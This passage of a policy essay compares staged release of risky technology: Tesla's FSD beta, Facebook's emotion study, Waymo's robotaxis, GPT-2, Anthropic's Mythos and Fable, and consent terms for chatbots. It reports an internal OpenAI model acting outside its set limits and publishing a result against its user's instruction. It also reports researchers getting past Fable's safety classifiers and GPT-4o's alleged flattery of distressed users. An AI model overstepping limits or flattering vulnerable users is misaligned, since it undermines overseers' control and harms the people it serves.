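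The California DMV then pursued Tesla over its advertising. Its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that the agency filed accusations in 2023 and found in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed the systems misleadingly. The agency gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla dropped the name from its California marketing by February 2026 and avoided the suspension. ArcaMax reports that Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, calling it "factually wrong" and "legally flawed".

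Among other statements, the DMV objected to Tesla's promise of trips with no action by the driver, the same sentence that Widen and Koopman had used to show that Tesla was building a Level 4 system. The department considered it a false claim about cars that could not drive themselves. Both readings may be correct, because a company can sincerely intend to build something and still mislead customers about having built it. But the DMV's reading protects people as buyers, without giving anyone the review or stopping rules that would come with a test.

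The 2026 rules still leave out driver assistance. But the California DMV continues to define an autonomous vehicle partly by the SAE levels, so a critic could presumably make the argument from design intent again. Tesla's plans would support that argument, because the company now aims to start the unsupervised driving it has promised customers in the second quarter of 2027, though only in areas where its robotaxis operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

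Companies with permits face much closer control. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Teslas can still use those freeways with their owners supervising the software. Some owners use Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*).

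On the law as it stood in 2021, Smith's argument seems the more persuasive, because it explains why the state would regulate tests with a human driver at all. It fits less well now that the software has gone from a small group of selected testers, which looks like a test programme, to more than a million subscribers, which looks like the market for a product. Tesla has therefore become harder to describe as running a test, even though it is exposing many more people to its unfinished software.

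### Facebook's emotion experiment

In the best-known case of a company experimenting on its users, Facebook spent a week in January 2012 changing what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its main page. The experiment, which involved no physical danger, tested whether people's moods spread through what they read online. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

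The researchers' software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user viewed their feed. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

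| What Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' positive posts | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Friends' negative posts | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

The largest change was about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts are also a rough measure of how people feel. The researchers replied that on a network of Facebook's size, even the smallest of these effects would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Their averages also cannot rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people.

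Many people were angry when they learned of the study, mostly because Facebook had not asked users' permission. The researchers had written that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

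The journal published an expression of concern in July 2014 but did not retract the paper. Its editor, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The case shows a gap in the rule. Facebook had produced generalizable knowledge and published it in a scientific journal, which went beyond ordinary product improvement. The protections still did not apply, because a private company had run the experiment.

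Facebook announced later that year that a panel of its senior staff would review sensitive research. Most product changes get less review than that, but the panel members were judging their own employer's research.

### Meyer's reply

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thought much of the anger was misplaced. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected their moods. Some earlier research suggested that friends' good news makes people feel worse about their own lives, while other work suggested that gloomy posts make readers gloomy too. People were outraged that Facebook tested which was true, but few would have noticed if it had simply changed everyone's feed based on either guess.

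An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. People tend to see the test as a risk imposed on its subjects and forget that the existing version is often just as untested. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Stricter rules for studies alone could lead to more untested changes, because a company could avoid the rules by changing its product without measuring the effects.

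Meyer and colleagues tested the idea in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, published in 2019 in the same journal as the Facebook study. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants on nine subjects, including health care, vehicle design and global poverty. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Some participants read that the director has safety precautions printed on the back of doctors' ID badges. Others read that the director puts the same list on a poster in the treatment rooms. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to one method or the other and, after a year, adopts whichever has the better survival rate.

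Each participant rated how appropriate the decision was. People often approved of using either the badge method or the poster method for every patient, but disapproved of the experiment comparing them. Lack of consent cannot easily explain the difference, since the director did not ask patients for permission in any version. The effect persisted when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

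Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disputed this. In their own studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy it tested. On that view, the public was angry with Facebook because it disliked a company hiding friends' happy posts, and would have been just as angry if Facebook had done so as a permanent policy.

Meyer's group responded in 2020 with five more studies of 1,955 people, in which each participant judged both policies and the experiment comparing them. Many objected to the experiment even though they approved of both policies. The aversion to experiments is therefore probably real, but the studies did not measure how much of the anger at Facebook came from it.

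These studies also measure what people think, and people with inconsistent views can resolve them in either direction. Meyer would like them to accept more experiments, but someone else could conclude from the same results that hospitals and companies should have to justify untested policies more carefully.

### When the untested option is a new hazard

Meyer's argument is strongest when a company would be entitled to give everybody either version. This is true of badges and posters, and of many changes to a chatbot, such as whether it answers briefly or at length. Having a review board approve every such comparison would take much effort and add little protection.

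Tesla's beta was different because one of the options introduced a new danger. In October 2020 the alternative to the software was an ordinary driver in the same car, whose risks were at least familiar. Someone who objected to letting a few owners try the beta would very likely also have objected to installing it in every Tesla, so their objection was not an example of the A/B illusion. The same distinction applies to Anthropic's browser extension, which attackers could still sometimes hijack when the pilot began. Meyer's argument would apply well to an A/B test of two defences, but the decision to let the model act in customers' browsers at all needs a separate justification.

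Her reasoning still matters once a company has decided to release something risky, because trying it on a small group first harms fewer people than giving it to everyone. Random assignment would also have made Tesla's data more useful. The first recipients were supposed to be careful drivers, who would probably have had fewer crashes with or without the software. If Tesla had chosen at random among willing owners of similar cars and compared those who got the software with those who didn't, it could have learned more about whether the software itself helped. Serious crashes are rare, though, so the trial would have needed a lot of driving.

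The lack of a proper comparison in a public beta gives critics a stronger argument than simply objecting to experiments on people. Under the Common Rule, the importance of the knowledge a study is expected to produce counts in its favour, and a poor design counts against it. A public beta that exposes people to danger without a proper comparison might fail on both grounds. If so, Tesla would have done better, ethically as well as scientifically, to run something closer to a real experiment.

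Small trials protect people less when a product's harm spreads beyond its users. If Facebook had hidden the wrong posts, it would mostly have harmed the people whose feeds it changed. A model with the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra might let one malicious customer attack millions of people who have never used it. Giving the model to 1% of customers would not limit the risk to 1% of the public, and the people without access would not be a safe control group.

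## The case for widening access only as evidence builds up

Some supporters of iterative deployment accept that certain failures appear only in real use, but want strict limits on how companies look for them. They think a company may learn from its customers if it starts with few people and has to pass a test before adding more, and if someone can stop it.

The test a company uses to decide when to widen access matters more than the number of steps it takes. A company that goes from 1,000 users to 10,000 because a month has passed is following a schedule. That month of use supports the expansion only if some result during it would have made the company wait.

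### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) gives this view a philosophical basis. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have not operated it enough to judge its risks and benefits from experience, so a new bridge of a familiar design would not count.

The argument starts from the "control dilemma", which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on the technology too heavily to change it. Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on predicting the effects better. Van de Poel expects surprises even with better predictions, and would rather introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. The philosopher Karl Popper had recommended reforming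 society in the same piecemeal way.

Van de Poel took four principles from medical ethics, looked at how three codes for research on people (including the Common Rule) apply them, and adapted the results into 16 conditions for technology.

| Principle | What the conditions ask for |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm (1–7) | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. Monitor the technology, with care for privacy. Be able and willing to change or stop it. Contain the risks. Scale up deliberately. Stay flexible, so that society can still switch to something else. Do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises. |
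| Doing good (8–9) | Have reason to expect social benefits. Settle who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy (10–13) | Inform the people affected. Get approval from bodies with democratic legitimacy. Give those affected some influence over the experiment, and let them withdraw. |
| Justice (14–16) | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they benefit in particular. Share dangers and benefits fairly. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it. |

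Several of these conditions are of little use alone. Monitoring does not protect anyone if the company cannot stop the experiment, and starting small achieves little if the product soon becomes too entrenched to withdraw.

The eighth condition is surprisingly weak, and almost any commercial product would meet it. Van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit, not that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to compare the two. The first condition is much harder to meet. Tesla's 2020 beta started small and Tesla could withdraw it, but the company could have learned at least some of the same things from paid, trained test drivers.

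Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and warns against using them as a checklist. That is sensible for a framework meant to cover everything from sunscreen to nuclear power, but it leaves each industry to work out how many people a company should start with and what evidence should allow it to add more.

### Waymo's stages

Waymo's robotaxi service is probably the best-documented attempt to widen access only as evidence builds up. In 2017, the company began carrying selected "early riders" in the suburbs of Phoenix, with a trained specialist in the car. In the summer of 2019, it started driving a few hundred of them without a specialist, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). These riders had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Driverless trips made up 5–10% of Waymo's rides in 2020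 until October, when the company opened them to the public (Waymo, 2020).

Waymo took more steps in San Francisco. Employees rode first, in early 2021, and in August 2021 Waymo invited members of the public to join them, still with a specialist on board. Hundreds were riding by January 2022. Before removing the specialist, Waymo evaluated the software in steadily harder conditions, including dense traffic and streets full of pedestrians on a Saturday night (Waymo, 2022). Employees were again the first to ride without a specialist, according to Waymo's March 2022 update, and invited members of the public followed in its December 2022 expansion. Waymo reported receiving the state's permit to charge for driverless rides in August 2023. It dropped its waiting list in June 2024, after nearly 300,000 people had signed up (Waymo, 2024).

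Waymo mostly changed one thing at a time. When it took the specialist out of the car in San Francisco in the spring of 2022, it went back to carrying employees before it invited anyone else. If problems had appeared, Waymo would have had a fairly good idea why. Anthropic, by contrast, added users to its browser extension and gave the model more independence in the same step.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides whether to make a major change, such as introducing new software, expanding the service area or removing the specialist. Waymo asks whether the change would create an unreasonable risk. If it cannot show that the system is ready, it delays the change and works on the problems. Engineers and safety staff weigh the results of many methods, and issues that need senior management go to an internal Safety Board. This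 is probably better than relying on one number, which engineers might learn to satisfy without making the car safer, but it makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether a change passed clearly or narrowly.

Waymo now moves through the stages much faster. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Dallas and four other cities. In each new city, the company compares the software's driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where needed. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* reported that it invited a small number of Dallas riders in February 2026. By mid-August it had carried nearly 150,000 people there and opened the service to everyone (Waymo, 2026). Moving from the first invited riders to open access took about six months in Dallas, compared with 18 months in San Francisco.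 In September the company began inviting riders in three more cities, bringing the total to 14, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

Shorter stages are reasonable if most of what Waymo learned in San Francisco also applies in Dallas, and comparison with a baseline is a way to check this. Waymo says it finds fewer local peculiarities with each city, but does not say how large a difference from the baseline would delay a launch.

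### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts below are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
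|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, at 48%. All these figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

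This analysis is Waymo's own and builds on *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in which Kusano, Scanlon and other company researchers covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's crashes come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. The researchers adjust the human rates for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people do not report to the police. They do not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. The comparison covers surface streets, so it does not measure how safe the cars were on the California freeways from which the DMV barred them in November.

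The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, reached a fairly similar result with a different method. Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) records 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

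Waymo's cars therefore seem to be considerably safer than human drivers where they operate, despite faults found since launch. It is harder to know how much the stages contributed to this, because no company has used the same cars and software without them. The stages did put a specialist in the car while the software was at its worst.

### GPT-2

AI companies were experimenting with staged release at about the same time. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Anyone could download each version, so each stage released a more powerful model rather than giving more people access. OpenAI could withhold later versions but couldn't recall any it had already published.

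These steps support Miles Brundage's side of the 2025 dispute over whether the release was an early case of iterative deployment. Brundage also pointed out that security experts had appreciated the caution, according to Ijaz in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*.

OpenAI's better point is that caution should be in proportion to what a model can do, and GPT-2 could do very little by current standards. But in February 2019 OpenAI did not know how people would use the model, and nine months was a short time to spend finding out.

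The dispute matters for later models because when a staged release goes well, the staging tends to look unnecessary afterwards. A company that counts every uneventful stage as wasted caution will eventually stop using stages, even though a smooth release doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic had stronger reasons for caution with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model generally. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous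 outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to some 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a successor in two forms. The existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards on.

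Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If one detects a request in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, but this affected under 5% of sessions on average. Before the release, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and did not find one. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

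Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could produce the same results as those in Amazon's report, so the technique had not unlocked any of the abilities that made Mythos unusually dangerous. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos. Fable came back on 1 July.

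Anthropic expanded access to this model from about 200 organisations to the general public in one day, whereas Waymo had widened access gradually. Anthropic has instead gradually widened the range of subjects on which the public can use the model's full abilities. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules over several weeks to allow more harmless questions, which cut biology-related blocking by about 85%. Requests about virology and toxicology still go to a weaker model. Widening access by subject may suit AI models better than widening it by number of users, since even one malicious customer could do great harm with full access.

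The two months with selected partners gave defenders time to repair software and showed Anthropic how capable the model was. But the partners were trusted organisations with no reason to attack the safeguards, so their good conduct was no evidence that the safeguards would withstand attackers. Anthropic had to rely on hired and volunteer attackers to test that, and within days of the public release Amazon's researchers had found something those attackers had missed.

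### OpenAI's long-running model

A first stage can also take place entirely inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that it had used only internally and that had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, so the company paused access.

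Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then reopened the model to limited internal use and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This is close to what van de Poel asks for. Few people had access, OpenAI was monitoring them, and it was willing to stop. The test for restarting was the weak point, because OpenAI had used the observed failures to design its new evaluations. Replaying similar sessions therefore showed mainly that it could now catch known problems. A new kind of failure might still get through, which is a good reason to have kept access limited the second time.

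Internal use was not fully contained either. In one case, the model published a result on a public website although its user had told it to report only within the company. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the result and begun to use it. The incident did little harm, but it suggests that an autonomous model's effects can spread beyond a small group of users.

### How much protection do the stages give?

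A small group of users will encounter few rare events. Suppose a robotaxi has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 trips. If 300 early riders take ten trips each, there is roughly a three in four chance that none of them will encounter it. The company may then see a clean record and open the service to everyone with the fault still in place.

Supporters of staging can reply that early stages are for finding common faults, which a few hundred people will find without exposing a whole city to them. Later stages can be large. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas before opening the service to everyone. Even so, the rarest faults will appear only after general release, however carefully a company stages access. A robotaxi company can survive that if each failure harms a few people and it can repair the software quickly. This argument is less reassuring for a model like Mythos,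 because its first serious failure might also be the worst.

Early users can be unrepresentative as well as few. This matters less for robotaxis than for driver assistance, because a careful passenger does not make the software drive better. The choice of streets matters more for robotaxis, and Waymo started in suburban Phoenix. Because of the non-disclosure agreements, the public also heard about the early driverless rides mostly from Waymo. The choice of users matters a great deal for AI models. OpenAI's employees and Anthropic's partners were unlikely to attempt fraud or build weapons, so a company that wants to know how criminals will use its model has to recruit people to act like criminals.

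A bigger problem is that the company usually decides for itself whether it has passed. Waymo determines when its cars are ready, and OpenAI decided when to restore access to its model. Anthropic did say in April that it would need "strong enough" safeguards before a general release, but it also decides what counts as strong enough. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, explained the timing by saying that the company felt more confident in its guardrails. That may well have been true, but customers could not have checked it.

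A government can set some of the tests, as California does, though its tests are fairly loose so far. Light vehicles need a total of 100,000 miles of testing before deployment, and Waymo's fleet has driven more than 2,700 times that distance. The state can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define the term. IIHS also warns that federal data are not good enough to track a large expansion. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

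Competition tempts companies to shorten the stages. In April, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind, and it released one to the public less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. This timing doesn't prove that commercial pressure set the date. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, and good engineering can legitimately shorten a stage. But Penn also said that the company wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could", and a company can come to accept almost any evidence as sufficient when a rival launches.

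A company could make this suspicion easier to test by publishing, before a stage begins, which results would end the stage and which would extend it. If the company then ended the stage early, outsiders could see whether it had met the standard or lowered it. As a start, Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to obtain. An agreed scale like this might have spared Anthropic's customers much of the June shutdown, if Amazon's finding had scored as low as Anthropic believes it should.

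Tests that apply to every company would also reduce the penalty for waiting. The US government took a step in that direction when it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It proposes a voluntary standard for the industry but also wants regulation that binds all frontier developers equally. Until such regulation exists, a company that extends a stage because the evidence is weak will probably lose customers to one that does not.

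## Whether a paying customer's agreement is informed consent

Releasing an unfinished product to a small group first limits how many people it can hurt, but that group still bears the risk. Companies can answer that those people agreed. Tesla's customers had to accept a blunt warning before they could use the beta, and people who open a ChatGPT account accept OpenAI's terms. Both agreements may be good enough for a sale but fall short of the consent a researcher would need from test subjects.

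### What valid consent requires

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace the change in medicine from the Hippocratic tradition, which encouraged physicians to hide most things from the patient, to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the medical atrocities of the Second World War. In modern medical ethics, consent requires information, a voluntary choice and the capacity to make it. The person must understand the information as well as receive it, because a company can disclose a risk in a way that few customers take in. The person must also be able to withdraw consent.

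A contract requires much less than informed consent does. A customer who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms is usually bound by them, and they often limit what the customer can claim if something goes wrong. The Common Rule forbids researchers from asking subjects to give up their legal rights in that way.

### How the terms of Tesla's beta changed

About 2,000 Tesla employees and enthusiasts tested the software in its first year, according to CUNY's journalism school (2021). They had to accept a warning, which the car-buying site Edmunds reproduced. In it, Tesla admitted that the software might do the wrong thing at the worst time and told them to use it only if they would stay attentive at all times and be ready to act immediately.

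In September 2021 Tesla let other owners ask to join the beta if they had paid for the package and allowed the company to score their driving. The Safety Score counted hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely and similar behavior, so it mostly measured how well people drove without the software. Noticing a mistake by software that has driven well for the past hour is a different skill. Musk planned to add about 1,000 testers a day. In November 2022 Tesla dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to anyone in North America who had bought the package and asked for it.

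| Date | Who could use the software in the US | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Employees and owners whom Tesla selected | $8,000, soon $10,000 |
| September 2021 | Owners who asked and had a high enough Safety Score | $10,000 |
| November 2022 | Any owner who had paid and asked | $15,000 |
| Spring 2024 | Any owner with a suitable car, with a month's free trial | $12,000, then $8,000 |
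| Since February 2026 | Subscribers and earlier buyers | Subscription only, $99 a month |

Tesla stopped selling the software outright in February 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

After the California DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, Tesla changed the product's name from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). In the software itself, "(Supervised)" replaced "Beta" in spring 2024. Customers no longer saw a label marking the product as unfinished, but the new one made clear that they had to supervise it. In October 2026 Tesla still claimed only "7x safer" for the software on its German website, Lambert reports, short of the tenfold improvement at which Musk had promised to drop Autopilot's beta label.

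### Whether the name undercut the warning

Tesla was unusually frank in its disclosure about how bad a mistake could be, but it gave much less information about how often mistakes happened. A person can't weigh a risk without some idea of how likely it is.

NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that it had seen reports of non-disclosure agreements that stopped testers from sharing unfavourable information about the software or discussing it with certain people. It said any agreement that might discourage testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was "unacceptable", and ordered Tesla to hand over copies of the agreements. If the reports were right, someone deciding in 2021 whether to join could not have relied on earlier testers for a full account of the software's problems.

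Critics of the name thought it undermined the warning from the start. Steven Shladover, who had studied automated driving at Berkeley for 40 years, told NDTV that Tesla was "actively misleading people" about what the system could do. Gautam Narang, who runs the autonomous delivery company Gatik, told Fortune (2020) that overpromising could confuse the public and, after accidents, turn people against the technology.

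In late 2025, after reviewing Tesla's marketing and surveys of people who had seen it, a California administrative law judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous in a way that misled people.

Tesla answered that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. It also called the term "aspirational" and said that the state had tolerated it for years, according to WardsAuto. In the lawsuit it filed against the DMV in February 2026, Tesla argued that the agency had never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). The argument that no reasonable person would take the name literally does little to show informed consent, because buyers who ignore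 the name learn nothing about the product from it, and buyers who believe it are misinformed about the risk they are accepting.

Some evidence suggests that a system's name affects what drivers think is safe. In 2019 IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers the names of several driver-assistance systems, but not their makers, and asked what they thought was safe to do while using them. Nearly half thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the others. However, these drivers had not seen Tesla's warning, and most had never used the system.

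Officials have disagreed about whether adding "(Supervised)" to the name of Tesla's driver-assistance system makes the driver's role clear. The California DMV accepted that it did when Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry considered the name misleading even with that word, because the system does not take over the whole driving task. Lambert reports that Tesla had offered in September to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" and in return got the minister's support for approval across the EU. ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026) called the new name more honest. The rest of Tesla's German sales page stayed much the same, including the promise that the car would drive owners "almost anywhere" under their supervision.

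A Munich court found the older name, "Autopilot", misleading in July 2020 (Page, 2020, *German court rules that Tesla's use of Autopilot 'misleading'*), but Tesla reportedly won the case two years later (Loveday, 2022, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*).

Tesla's other messages probably did as much damage as the name. NHTSA complained that the company's account on X had shared posts showing drivers not paying attention. One was about a man who used the software to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* quotes the agency's worry that such posts would lead people to treat the system as a "chauffeur or robotaxi". Tesla posted that story in April 2024, during the free trial, so many of the people trying the software had not asked to be testers.

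The first testers, by contrast, were enthusiasts who knew the software was unfinished, and probably few of them thought the car could drive itself. Their difficulty was staying attentive once they were using it. Musk admitted that the beta "at times can seem so good that vigilance isn't necessary, but it is". An owner can understand this when agreeing to test the software and still look at a phone three weeks later. In 2020 Tesla did not use the camera inside the car to check where drivers were looking, and Edmunds found the steering-wheel sensor easy to satisfy. Tesla was therefore largely relying on a promise its customers had made before they knew how hard it would be to keep.

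### Refusing and leaving

Nobody has to buy a Tesla, and an owner can switch the beta software off at any moment. On those points the beta compares well with much medical research, in which a sick person may have few other options.

Customers who bought Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" when it went on sale in 2016 had waited four years for a car that would drive through a city, and the beta was the only way to get anything like it. If they refused to test it, they went without what they had paid for. They were not coerced, but their choice was less free than that of a new customer, who could read the warning and decide not to buy.

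Leaving the beta had a similar cost, since owners did not get their $10,000 back. With a monthly subscription, a dissatisfied customer now loses $99 at most. Customers' data are harder to withdraw. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that once a developer has trained a system on someone's records, removing the influence of those records is extremely difficult without retraining the system. They are writing about generative AI, but the same is probably true of a driving system that learned from a customer's trips.

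### What chatbot users agree to

Chatbot users accept broader terms and see less of the testing that follows. OpenAI tells them that it may use their conversations to improve its services, that it does research, and that the services change. It doesn't normally tell individual users when they are in an A/B test. Occasionally users see two ChatGPT answers and are asked which is better, which makes the test obvious, but more often each user sees only one version.

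OpenAI has also changed models with little or no notice. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with GPT-5. Some users who had become attached to GPT-4o complained, and within days OpenAI restored it, but only for paying customers. The following month, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some emotional conversations to another model. OpenAI explained that it was testing a way to handle sensitive conversations more safely.

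Users can keep their conversations out of training and deployment simulations, but they generally can't refuse an A/B test or a new model without leaving the service.

Customers' consent is hard to make specific. Under EU data protection law, consent has to cover each purpose for which a company uses someone's data, although companies can sometimes rely on other legal grounds. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can foresee those purposes. In their example, a voice actor agrees to narrate audiobooks, and the actor's synthetic voice could later give financial advice or make political endorsements. A ChatGPT user who ticked a box about improving models probably imagined something like training, not an unreleased model answering their old messages.

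Most of this testing does little harm, and asking permission to compare two styles of answer would mainly give users more boxes to tick. Asking permission before sending distressed users to a safer model might have delayed a useful protection. Consent matters more when a change could affect someone's judgement or health, as with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A general agreement made months earlier is also least informative about changes of this kind.

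### Minors and people in distress

The wrongful-death suits over GPT-4o involve users whose ability to consent is most in doubt. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson (2026), the law firm representing his parents, describes their case as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. His parents allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them.

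OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

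That last argument might help OpenAI in court, but it is a weak basis for claiming consent. A researcher who wants to study a teenager normally has to ask the parents and then the teenager. OpenAI left it to teenagers to ask their parents, and had no reliable way of knowing whether they had. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued.

Adults can also lose the capacity to consent after signing up. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Most people with bipolar disorder can make their own decisions most of the time, and barring them from chatbots would be insulting and impractical. But someone who agreed to the terms when well may be unable to judge the risk during a manic episode,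 when the risk is highest. A form signed at the start can't solve this problem, so the company would have to notice the change and respond to it. This is why the allegation about what OpenAI's systems detected matters so much.

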